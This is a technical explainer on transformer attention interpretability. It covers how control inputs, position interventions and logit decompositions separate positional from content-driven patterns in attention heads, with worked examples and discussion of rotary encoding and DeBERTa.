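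A head may also behave differently on text unlike anything in its training. Most of the diagonals that Cheng and colleagues found remained on random tokens, but several changed greatly in strength. A pattern can disappear on random tokens even though position helps to produce it. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, for example, depends on an apostrophe being in the right place, which rarely happens with random tokens.

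Shuffling tokens doesn't change which words appear or how often. A duplicate-token head therefore still finds matches, but they are scattered and no longer form a stripe. The effect depends on the size of the shuffled units. Shuffling a table's rows instead of its tokens leaves every separator in place, and the stripes remain.

Reversing a text, unlike shuffling it, keeps neighbours together, but it flips the sign of every offset between the same two tokens. With a causal mask, each token can then see only the tokens that used to follow it. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reversed the input to a model that scores steps of reasoning, and the scores became no better than chance. The paper concludes that this failure doesn't show whether such a model could use evidence from the right, because the model had learned to use its rotary encoding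 on text in the usual order.

Repeating a single token removes all differences in content, but in a rotary model this control can't show whether a head normally depends on content. If there is no start marker, all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, so their weighted average is the same whatever the weights are. Every position therefore passes the same vector to the next layer, where the same thing happens again. The queries and keys, before rotation, are identical across positions in every layer, so all the logit maps are exactly Toeplitz, including those of induction heads. The maps do show how each head's logits vary with offset for that one token.

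Averaging over unrelated texts avoids strange inputs, but it keeps content that is tied to a position or an offset. The plus and equals signs in Song and Zhong's sums are tied to a position. A head that links nouns to their adjectives would have a stripe at offset 1 in the average over English texts. That stripe should mostly disappear on random tokens, so it helps to run both controls.

### Changing the positions

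Shifting the position indices means numbering a text's tokens from, say, 500 instead of 0. In GPT-2, this tests whether a head depends on absolute position. It also means the first token no longer gets GPT-2's unusual first position vector, which may change the bright first column. In a rotary model, the shift changes nothing except rounding errors, because positions affect the logits only through their differences.

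Stretching the indices does affect a rotary model. If the tokens have positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, no two tokens are at offset 1, so the previous-token head with three frequencies spreads its attention weight over several tokens. With 20 tokens, the last query puts about 35% on itself, 35% on the previous token and 29% on the token four places back. A head that matches content through slowly rotating pairs would hardly change.

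In models that add position vectors, one can permute those vectors instead of shuffling the tokens. Without a causal mask, the two experiments are equivalent, since both change which token goes with which position vector, and their maps differ only in the order of rows and columns. A causal mask breaks this equivalence because the permuted vectors no longer match the order that the mask imposes.

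Setting the position vectors to zero removes both the information about token order and the vectors' average, which the model normally receives with every token. Layer normalization then enlarges what remains. Replacing each position vector with the average avoids most of this problem.

Poor performance after such a change doesn't prove that the task requires a positional encoding. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed the encodings from trained language models. After brief further training, the models kept their abilities at their original text lengths and could also handle longer texts. The encodings had mainly helped the models learn faster during their original training.

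The last control leaves some rotary pairs unrotated to identify which frequencies produce a diagonal, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The unrotated pairs can still match content.

Stopping all rotation can make absolute position easier to detect. When Ruscio and colleagues did this throughout three models, absolute position explained 2.1 to 3.2 times as large a share of the variance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share rose from 0.014 to 0.041. They conclude that the unrotated queries and keys expose positional information that earlier layers have written into the token vectors. Part of the rise could also come from a smaller total variance, since rotation makes logits vary with offset and stopping it may remove that variation.

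All the interventions on position also affect later layers, so a stripe in layer 10 may disappear only because layer 2 no longer works. To test a single head, one can save its normal input vectors and change only its queries and keys.

### Position without an encoding

Removing the positional encoding from a left-to-right model doesn't remove positional information, because the model can recover it from the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues found that probes could predict absolute position from the internal vectors of left-to-right models without the encoding, throughout the network.

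A simple calculation shows what the mask does. Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly and that the value vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The output at position $i$ is the average of the first $i$ value vectors. For a later position $j$, the two averages have $i$ vectors in common, and their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{i/j}$$

The outputs at positions 10 and 11 have a similarity of 0.95, and those at 10 and 20 have 0.71. A heatmap of these similarities has a bright diagonal, but it isn't Toeplitz because the values depend on the ratio of the positions. The band widens towards the bottom right. Similarity stays above 0.9 for about 2 places after position 10 and about 23 places after position 100.

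Training weakens this pattern. On Zuo and colleagues' four tasks, nearer tokens had more similar vectors in the last layer at least 99% of the time before training and 76% to 85% of the time afterwards. The pattern disappeared when they started from much larger random weights, probably because attention then concentrates on a few tokens and the averages at neighbouring positions have less in common.

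A vector's length could also indicate its position, because the average of a larger number of unrelated vectors is shorter. Zuo and colleagues found that this ordering by length was often unreliable after training and was reversed in the last layer of one model.

If the input is one repeated token with no start marker, a model without a positional encoding has no positional information. Its vectors are identical at every position, so all logits are equal and the attention map shows only the fading caused by the mask. With random tokens, the outputs differ between positions and the model can recover position. Comparing the two inputs therefore helps show whether a diagonal in such a model depends on the averaging.

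### Changing names and places separately

*Interpretability in the Wild* includes an unusually complete test that changes content and position independently. The task is to finish sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a ring to", where the answer is "Mary". A group of heads in GPT-2 small produces a signal that steers later heads away from the name that has occurred twice. The researchers tested whether this signal identifies the name itself or its position in the sentence.

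They ran altered sentences through the model, saved the output of these heads and inserted it into a run on the original sentence. Some altered sentences had different names in the same places, and others had the two names swapped. The table shows how much higher the model then scored the correct name than the wrong one. Negative values mean the wrong name scored higher.

| Signal about the name | Original place | Swapped place |
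|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position lowers the score by 4.4 to 4.9, while swapping the name lowers it by only 1.8 to 2.2. The signal that directs the later heads' attention therefore depends more on where the names are than on what they are, even though the attention map looks like a clear case of content because the last word attends to "Mary".

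The positional part seems to be the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Using sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the mentions left the score almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56.

### How much of a map position explains

Comparing heatmaps by eye misses small changes, so it is useful to calculate how much of the variation in a head's logits follows position. The calculation has three steps:

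1. In each text, subtract the mean of every row of logits. Softmax ignores such constants, so they shouldn't count as structure.
2. Average the centred logits over many unrelated texts, cell by cell.
3. Average the result along each diagonal.

Dividing the sum of squares after the second step by the sum before it gives the share that position explains. Using the sum after the third step instead gives the share that offset alone explains. Each average must be counted once for every cell it replaces.

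With a causal mask, every row must cover the same set of offsets, such as 0 to 99. Otherwise the rows have different lengths and means, and subtracting the means would make a perfectly Toeplitz map look irregular. It is also best to leave out the start marker, because its large logits can dominate the total.

The following numbers are illustrative. They show logits at offsets 0, 1 and 2 for two query positions in two texts.

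| Text | Query position | Logits | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4, 7, 1 | 0, 3, −3 |
| B | 10 | 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| A | 11 | 0, 2, 1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| B | 11 | 2, 8, 5 | −3, 3, 0 |

The squares of the centred logits add up to 40. Averaging over the texts gives (0, 2, −2) for query 10 and (−2, 2, 0) for query 11. The squares of these averages add up to 16, or 32 across both texts, so position explains 80% of the total. Averaging along the diagonals gives (−1, 2, −1). Its squares add up to 6, or 24 across all four rows, so offset explains 60%. Absolute position adds 20%, and the remaining 20% varies with the text.

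Two texts are far too few in practice. If a head's logits depended only on content, and the content varied independently between texts, $N$ texts would still give a positional share of about $1/N$, or 50% with two texts and 1% with 100.

Ruscio and colleagues published the closest measure, which is how much the fit improves when absolute position is added as linear terms. The improvement averaged only 0.012 in Llama-3.2-1B and was nearly the same on random tokens, but it reached 0.24 in one Mistral head. Linear terms can miss waves and other curved patterns, which the averages over texts would detect.

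A high positional share can hide an important response to content. Suppose a previous-token head gives a logit of 6 at offset 1 and 0 at the other 99 offsets, except that in one row out of 100 it also gives a logit of 10 to a matching token at another offset. Offset still explains about 97% of the variance, but in the row with the match, softmax puts 98% of the attention on the matching token and less than 2% on the previous one.

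Checking the rows that fit worst would reveal this behaviour, and so would testing on repeated random blocks, where every row of the second copy has a match. The share that offset explains would fall to about a quarter if the block length varied widely between inputs, but with a fixed length the matches would all fall on one diagonal and the calculation would count them as positional.

### What a surviving pattern leaves open

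If a stripe stays in place when the tokens and their repetitions change, the head doesn't need particular content to produce it. The head may still respond to content that the test didn't include, as in the rare-match example. It may also pass content on, as previous-token heads do for induction heads, even if its own attention map never changes.

The controls show what produces a pattern, but not whether the pattern affects the model's output. Testing that requires an ablation, which means disabling part of the model and measuring what changes. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, disabled only the directional part of rotary heads by removing the sine term from each pair's contribution, $\alpha\cos\theta\Delta + \beta\sin\theta\Delta$. The sine term distinguishes a token before the query from one equally far after it.

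In head 2 of layer 5 of the language model Pythia-410m, this flattened the peak at offset 1. The model's loss on repeated random tokens, which measures how badly it predicts the second copy, rose from 0.52 to 2.24. In Llama-3-8B, changing head 26 of layer 14 had the largest effect, raising the loss from 0.30 to 0.91. Cheng and colleagues had found a strong previous-token stripe in the same head of the model's instruction-tuned version.

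Li altered the other strong previous-token heads in the same way, and most of these changes had almost no effect. The stripes of these heads may look just as clear in an attention map, so a stripe's clarity is a poor guide to its importance.

An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because other heads may take over. *Interpretability in the Wild* disabled the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. The model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because several backup heads became more active.

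An ablation that has an effect needs to be compared with ablating other heads. Ruscio and colleagues disabled the 52 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attend most to the attention sink, and their measure of absolute position fell by 8%. Disabling 52 random heads lowered it by 17%, so the first result doesn't show that the sink heads have a special role.

A trained model can also depend on a mechanism that it could have learned to do without. Li trained small two-layer rotary models with a penalty that removed the sine terms from the start. These models took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction but ended up just as good at it. Their previous-token heads still peaked at offset 1, using cosine terms alone.

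## Splitting the attention score into position and content

Control inputs show whether a pattern depends on content, but they can disturb the rest of the model. Another approach leaves the input unchanged and splits each attention logit into parts that come from position and from content. In the first layer of a model that adds position vectors, the split is simple algebra. In deeper layers, it requires averaging over many texts. Rotary encoding prevents a clean split because it multiplies content by a function of position.

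### Four terms in the first layer

Let $t_i$ be the token vector at position $i$ and $p_i$ the position vector. A first-layer head receives their sum, so its logit, before the division by $\sqrt d$, is $(t_i+p_i)^\top M (t_j+p_j)$, where $M$ is the query-key matrix. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

| Term | Name | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| $t_i^\top M t_j$ | content-content | both tokens |
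| $t_i^\top M p_j$ | content-position | the query's token and the key's position |
| $p_i^\top M t_j$ | position-content | the query's position and the key's token |
| $p_i^\top M p_j$ | position-position | both positions |

Only the position-position term is the same for every text. A model that adds a bias to its queries, as GPT-2 does, has two more terms, one for the key's token and one for the key's position. The key-position term is the steadily rising term that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's weights.

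Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted the four terms for BERT on a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms looked uniform. They suggest that a word has little to do with its absolute position, partly because BERT's training inputs join passages randomly, so a word can appear almost anywhere. However, if the plots average over the batch, they would smooth out any variation in the mixed terms that depends on particular words.

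They also built a model without the mixed terms, and its average score on a set of language tasks rose from 82.96 to 84.47. This is weak evidence that the mixed terms do harm, because the new model also had separate query and key matrices for positions and treated BERT's classification token specially. More than half of the gain also came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical.

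### A diagonal made by a mixed term

A mixed term can produce a diagonal that looks entirely positional. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, one for the token and one for the position. Every noun has the token vector $(2, 0)$, the word "and" has $(-2, 0)$, and position $i$ has the vector $(0, i)$, counting from 1. The query-key matrix is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

which multiplies the query's first entry by the key's second. The content-content, position-content and position-position terms are all 0. The content-position term is $2j$ if the query is a noun and $-2j$ if it is "and". Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the text "bread milk eggs tea" gives this attention map under a causal mask:

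| query ↓ / key → | bread | milk | eggs | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| eggs | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0 |
| tea | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The map has a bright main diagonal, although the position-position term is blank. Replacing "eggs" with "and" changes the third row to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so most of its attention goes to "bread".

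The example also exposes a weakness in the expansion, because the four terms depend not only on the model but also on which table holds the component that all the vectors share. If we subtract $(2, 0)$ from every token vector and add it to every position vector, the sums don't change, so the model and its attention maps are exactly the same. But now the nouns have the vector $(0, 0)$ and position $i$ has $(2, i)$, so the position-position term is $2j$ and accounts for the whole diagonal.

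### Replacing every token with the average

The average-token method that Wennberg and Henter used on ALBERT settles this question by convention. With $\bar t$ for the average token vector over the vocabulary, the logit becomes

$$(\bar t + p_i)^\top M (\bar t + p_j)$$

Moving a constant from one table to the other leaves $\bar t + p_i$ unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on how training divided the shared component. In the shopping example, the method attributes the diagonal to position if the average token resembles a noun. If nouns and words like "and" cancel out in the average, the average token is $(0, 0)$ and the method gives a blank map, which correctly implies that the diagonal depends on the words.

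Expanding the formula gives the position-position term, a constant, and two terms that pair the average token with a position. The term $p_i^\top M \bar t$ is constant within a row, so softmax cancels it. The term $\bar t^\top M p_j$ brightens or darkens whole columns, and under a causal mask it can produce a diagonal, as in the example.

An unweighted average over the vocabulary counts a rare word fragment as much as "the", but real text consists largely of common words. Weighting tokens by frequency would come closer to the positional pattern of a typical text.

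### What layer normalization does to the split

The expansion assumes that the head receives $t_i + p_i$ unchanged, but most models first apply layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and rescales the vector to a standard length. The subtraction acts on the token and position parts separately, so it causes no difficulty. The rescaling, however, divides both parts by the length of their sum, so the same position has a larger effect when the token vector is short. For example, if a position vector of length 3 is at right angles to a token vector of length 4, their sum has length 5, and the position part becomes 0.6 of the standard length. If the token vector has length 3 instead, the position part becomes 0.71 of the standard length.

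Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a way to approximate the normalized keys in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The query needs no approximation, because it depends only on its own token and position. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the approximation is

$$\frac{t_j+p_j}{\lVert t_j+p_j\rVert} \approx \frac{t_j+p_i}{\lVert t_j+p_i\rVert} + \frac{p_j-p_i}{\sqrt{\lVert p_j\rVert^2+C^2}}$$

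The first fraction treats the key's token as if it were at the query's position, so it depends on $j$ only through the token. The second adds the change in position vector between the two positions, divided by a typical length $C$. Because $C$ is the midpoint of the range of token vector lengths, this fraction contains no information about the token.

The approximation works because GPT-2's token and position vectors are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.15, and the length of the position vectors changes slowly with position. Moving a token a short distance therefore hardly changes the length of the sum. Using a typical length in the second fraction is a cruder approximation, since real lengths vary by about 20% from token to token. But this error has little effect near the query, where $p_j - p_i$ is small, and the formula is exact at the query's own position. Most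 first-layer heads put most of their attention on the previous 50 tokens, where the formula is most accurate.

To test the approximation, Gibson compared the approximate and true attention rows by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Over 100 web texts, the typical distance was 0.05, so the approximation moves about 5% of a row's attention to the wrong tokens. This figure covers only the six of the layer's 12 heads that spread their attention widely (heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10).

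### Positional kernels

Under the approximation, the logit is the sum of one part that depends on the key's position and another that depends on its token. Softmax turns sums into products, so each attention weight is a positional weight times a content factor, rescaled to make the row sum to 1. Gibson calls the row of positional weights the head's positional kernel. It is the attention the head would give if all the tokens before the query were identical.

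The kernels in GPT-2's first layer have three shapes. Local kernels concentrate on nearby tokens, slowly decaying ones spread over many, and uniform ones give nearly equal weight to the whole text. The kernels mostly shift with the query without changing shape, so they produce diagonal bands.

A kernel still depends on the query's token, because it combines the position-position and content-position terms. In the shopping example, it favours the latest token when the query is a noun and the earliest when the query is "and". Gibson found that real kernels depend only weakly on the query's token, which suggests that the content-position term varies little from word to word in these heads. This fits Ke and colleagues' plots of BERT, although the models differ.

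A head with a broad kernel and a weak response to content has an almost uninformative attention map, but its output can carry useful information. Gibson treated the six heads as a weighted average of the surrounding text and used the weights and one sample text to calculate how each word would affect the neurons that receive the heads' output. One neuron responds positively to "favour", "colour" and "Labour" and negatively to "favor", "color" and "defense", so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Across the neurons Gibson selected, the median correlation between the calculated and actual effects of the heads was 0.95 on 1,000 web texts.

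Some encodings give the kernel directly. ALiBi and the language model T5 add a bias to each logit. This bias depends only on the offset, and T5 learns its values in training. The kernel is the softmax of these biases, and layer normalization doesn't affect it because the model adds the biases after computing the dot product.

In later layers of any model with added position vectors, one can estimate a kernel by averaging a head's keys at each position over several hundred texts. The average key replaces the positional part, and its dot product with a chosen query gives the logits for the softmax. The keys already include the effect of normalization, so this method needs no formula for the lengths. As with other averages, the start of the text is best left out because of attention sinks.

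### Splitting the vectors in deeper layers

By the second layer, attention has mixed the tokens and there is no longer a separate position vector to subtract. Song and Zhong replace it with averages, in a procedure that works at any layer:

1. Run many texts of equal length through the model and save the vector at every position of every text.
2. Average all the vectors to get the global mean.
3. For each position, average over the texts and subtract the global mean. This gives the position mean.
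4. For each text, average over the positions and subtract the global mean. This gives the context mean, which mostly reflects the topic.
5. Subtract all three parts from each vector. What remains is the residual, which includes information about the particular token.

The four parts add up exactly to the original vector. The table shows a worked example for one coordinate of the vectors, using two texts and two positions.

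| Text | Position | Value | Global mean | Position mean | Context mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

To split the logits, Song and Zhong use the sum of the context mean and the residual as the content part. Passing the position and content parts through a head's query-key matrix gives the same four kinds of term as in the first layer. The global mean adds further terms, which had little effect on how Song and Zhong interpreted the plots. The terms add up exactly to the logits only if the averages come from the layer-normalized vectors, which are the head's input.

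Song and Zhong plotted the terms separately for heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM that take part in copying repeated text. The position-position term accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content-content term accounted for the duplicate-token and induction stripes. They conclude that induction heads match tokens instead of memorizing distances. Researchers can therefore use the component plots to identify an induction stripe as content-driven without changing the distance between the repeats. But the means should come from ordinary text, because if every sample repeats itself after the same number of tokens, the position means will include whatever the model computes about being in the second copy.

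These are selected heads, and Song and Zhong judged by eye which term matched the full map. For less obvious cases, one can measure each term's share by subtracting each row's mean from every term, then dividing the term's covariance with the full logit by the full logit's variance. The shares add up to 1, though a term that covaries negatively with the full logit has a negative share.

### Where the averages mislead

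A position mean also contains any content typical of that position, such as the plus and equals signs in Song and Zhong's sums. If every text starts at the beginning of an article, for example, the means for the first positions will include features of titles and opening sentences.

The opposite error occurs when a model tracks position relative to the text's structure. At any given position, for example, the number of words since the last full stop varies between texts, so averaging mostly removes it from the position means and leaves it in the residual. A head that uses this information will appear to respond to content. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual is not negligible and that they didn't study it thoroughly.

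The split is also less clean in some models than in others. Song and Zhong measured the cosine similarity between position means and context means, which would be 0 if the two were at right angles:

| Model | Similarity of position and context means |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19–0.32 |

The paper estimates a value of about 0.1 for random vectors, so Llama 2's position and context means overlap more than expected by chance. The paper describes this measure as an average in one place and a maximum in another, so the differences between models are more reliable than the values.

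If token and position vectors overlap, a head that only compares vectors for similarity will also match positions with topics. Song and Zhong proved that if the overlap is small and $M$ consists of a few matches between particular directions, one matrix can act almost like four separate matrices, each controlling one term. But small overlap doesn't make the mixed terms vanish. In the shopping example, the token and position vectors are at right angles, and a mixed term still produces the whole map because $M$ links the two directions.

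### Why rotary scores don't separate

A more basic problem with Llama 2 is that its position means don't include the effect of the rotation, which happens later, inside the head. The position-position term can therefore be nearly blank even when the head's attention map has a perfect diagonal.

In a rotary logit, the tokens determine both the amplitude $A_k$ and the phase $\varphi_k$ of each pair's cosine. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, point out that content therefore affects both how strongly a pair responds and the offset at which it peaks. In a pair with a frequency of 0.1 radians per position, two keys whose angles differ by 1 radian peak ten positions apart.

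With rotary encoding, the strength of the positional effect also depends on content. Halving the query vector halves every difference between the logits in its row, including those due to position. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) argues that a rotary head can strongly favor the previous token only by making its queries and keys longer or aligning them for that purpose. With added position vectors, the position-position term would remain even if the token vectors shrank to zero.

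Gu and colleagues write the logit matrix for added encodings as the sum of the four terms, plus a Toeplitz matrix of biases in models such as T5. For rotary encoding, they write the same four terms as complex numbers and multiply their sum entry by entry with a Toeplitz matrix, so position scales and rotates every match between tokens instead of adding to it.

Their formula has only one Toeplitz matrix, but an exact formula needs one for each rotary pair:

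$$L = \sum_k \mathrm{Re}\,(C_k \circ E_k)$$

Here $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication and $\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part. The entry of $C_k$ for a query and key is the query's pair $k$, as a complex number, times the complex conjugate of the key's. The matching entry of $E_k$ is $e^{\mathrm i\theta_k\Delta}$. Gu and colleagues replace all the $E_k$ with a single matrix by assuming that some intermediate frequency gives the same total. Their proof uses inequalities between complex numbers, which have no order. The frequency would also have to change with the content. At offset 1, a query and key that match only in the pair with frequency 1 need the factor $e^{\mathrm i}$, while two that match only in the pair with frequency 0.1 need $e^{0.1\mathrm i}$. Content and position do combine by multiplication, but the single matrix is a simplification.

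Because of the multiplication, what a rotary head matches may itself depend on position. Gibson gives the example of a head that prefers one token at even positions and another at odd ones, and says that a preliminary look at the Pythia language models didn't rule out something of this kind. The usual frequencies are too slow for a switch at every position, since the fastest pair takes about six positions to complete a turn, but a preference could reverse about every three positions.

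### Whether the mixing helps

Two groups tested how this mixing affects small models and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Gu and colleagues trained models to predict the distance between two marked words. The rotary model reached 92.6% accuracy and beat every additive encoding they tried, which they attribute to the way it multiplies content and position. Nearly all of this ability depended on one head in the first layer, and disabling that head lowered accuracy by about 60%.

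Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models to find a given letter in a string and report the letter a stated number of places to its left or right. The rotary model scored 11%, while their alternative, PoPE, scored 95%. PoPE keeps the cosines but gives each one a trained phase that is the same for all tokens, so content affects the size of a pair's response but not its preferred offset.

The results are compatible, because PoPE also multiplies content by a function of position. Together they suggest that multiplication can be useful and that the phase causes the trouble, although the two tasks differ. PoPE's advantage was much smaller on ordinary web text, where it lowered perplexity from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. PoPE also does not restore the four-term sum. The tokens still determine how much weight each cosine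 gets, so they can change which offset has the highest total.

### What one can compute for a rotary head

A rotary logit is an exact sum over pairs of dimensions, each with its own frequency, so each frequency can be plotted separately. Li rebuilt the full scores of trained models from their separate frequencies, with an error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) rearranged the tokens and measured whether each frequency's attention stayed in place or moved with them. High frequencies mostly behaved positionally, and low frequencies mostly followed the tokens. Some heads scored high on both measures at the highest frequencies, which can happen because perfectly even attention looks the same whether it stays or moves. A map for one frequency shows only what that pair would do alone, because the softmax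 of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes.

Another option is to compute the logits with and without rotation from the same queries and keys. In the previous-token head with three frequencies, the unrotated sum is 2.54 for every key, so the diagonal comes entirely from the rotation. But the unrotated score is the score the two vectors would have at offset 0, not pure content, and the vectors may contain position information from earlier layers. Models that rotate only some dimensions allow a better separation. Jonasson writes the score in these models as a sum over the rotated pairs plus a sum over the unrotated dimensions, and only the rotated part depends directly on the offset.

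The closest equivalent of the average-token method is to average the unrotated queries and keys. Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the averages over many tokens, and let $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_j$ be what remains of each vector. With $R_\Delta$ for the rotation over offset $\Delta$, the logit before division by $\sqrt d$ is

$$\bar q^\top R_\Delta^\top \bar k + \bar q^\top R_\Delta^\top \tilde k_j + \tilde q_i^\top R_\Delta^\top \bar k + \tilde q_i^\top R_\Delta^\top \tilde k_j$$

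The term with both averages depends only on the offset, so a rotary logit has a purely positional part. But the remainder after subtracting it still depends on position, because the rotation appears in every other term.

This positional curve is most informative when the queries and keys hardly vary, as Cheng and colleagues found in many slash-dominant heads. Comparing the curve with the head's average logit at each offset in real text is also useful. If the average queries and keys are the same at all positions, the two terms that pair an average with a deviation from the average cancel out over many tokens. Any gap between the curve and the measured average then comes from queries and keys that tend to match at that distance, such as those of adjectives and the nouns next to them.

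### A model built with separate terms

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, avoided the problem of separating the terms by designing a relative of BERT that computes them separately. Each token has a content vector, and a table holds one position vector for each offset, up to a limit of 512. The logit is

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot k^{r}_{i-j} + q^{r}_{j-i}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{3d}}$$

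where the superscript $r$ marks queries and keys computed from the table of offsets. The three terms are content-content, content-position and position-content. Anyone who runs the model can plot each one in any layer without an approximation.

DeBERTa keeps the mixed terms that Ke and colleagues removed and drops the position-position term that they kept. The two designs only partly conflict, because Ke and colleagues objected to matching words with absolute positions, while DeBERTa matches them with offsets. A word with no typical place in a text may still have a typical distance from related words. For example, He and colleagues note that "deep" and "learning" depend on each other much more when they are adjacent. They dropped the position-position term because they thought it would add little information once positions were relative.

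He and colleagues found that DeBERTa's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another stayed at 86.3% when it used the same query and key matrices for words and positions. This is evidence against the view of Ke and colleagues, who thought sharing these matrices was unreasonable.

DeBERTa has no position-position term, so it can produce a text-independent diagonal only if its content vectors share a component that responds to the offset, as the nouns do in the shopping example. He and colleagues plotted last-layer attention for only a few sentences. In those plots, RoBERTa has a clear main diagonal, while DeBERTa's is hardly visible. They attribute the difference to DeBERTa's addition of absolute positions just before the output, because the diagonal becomes more visible when they remove that step.

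Even in DeBERTa, the names of the terms are strictly accurate only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the content vectors include attention outputs that depended on offset, so the content-content term can also carry positional information.
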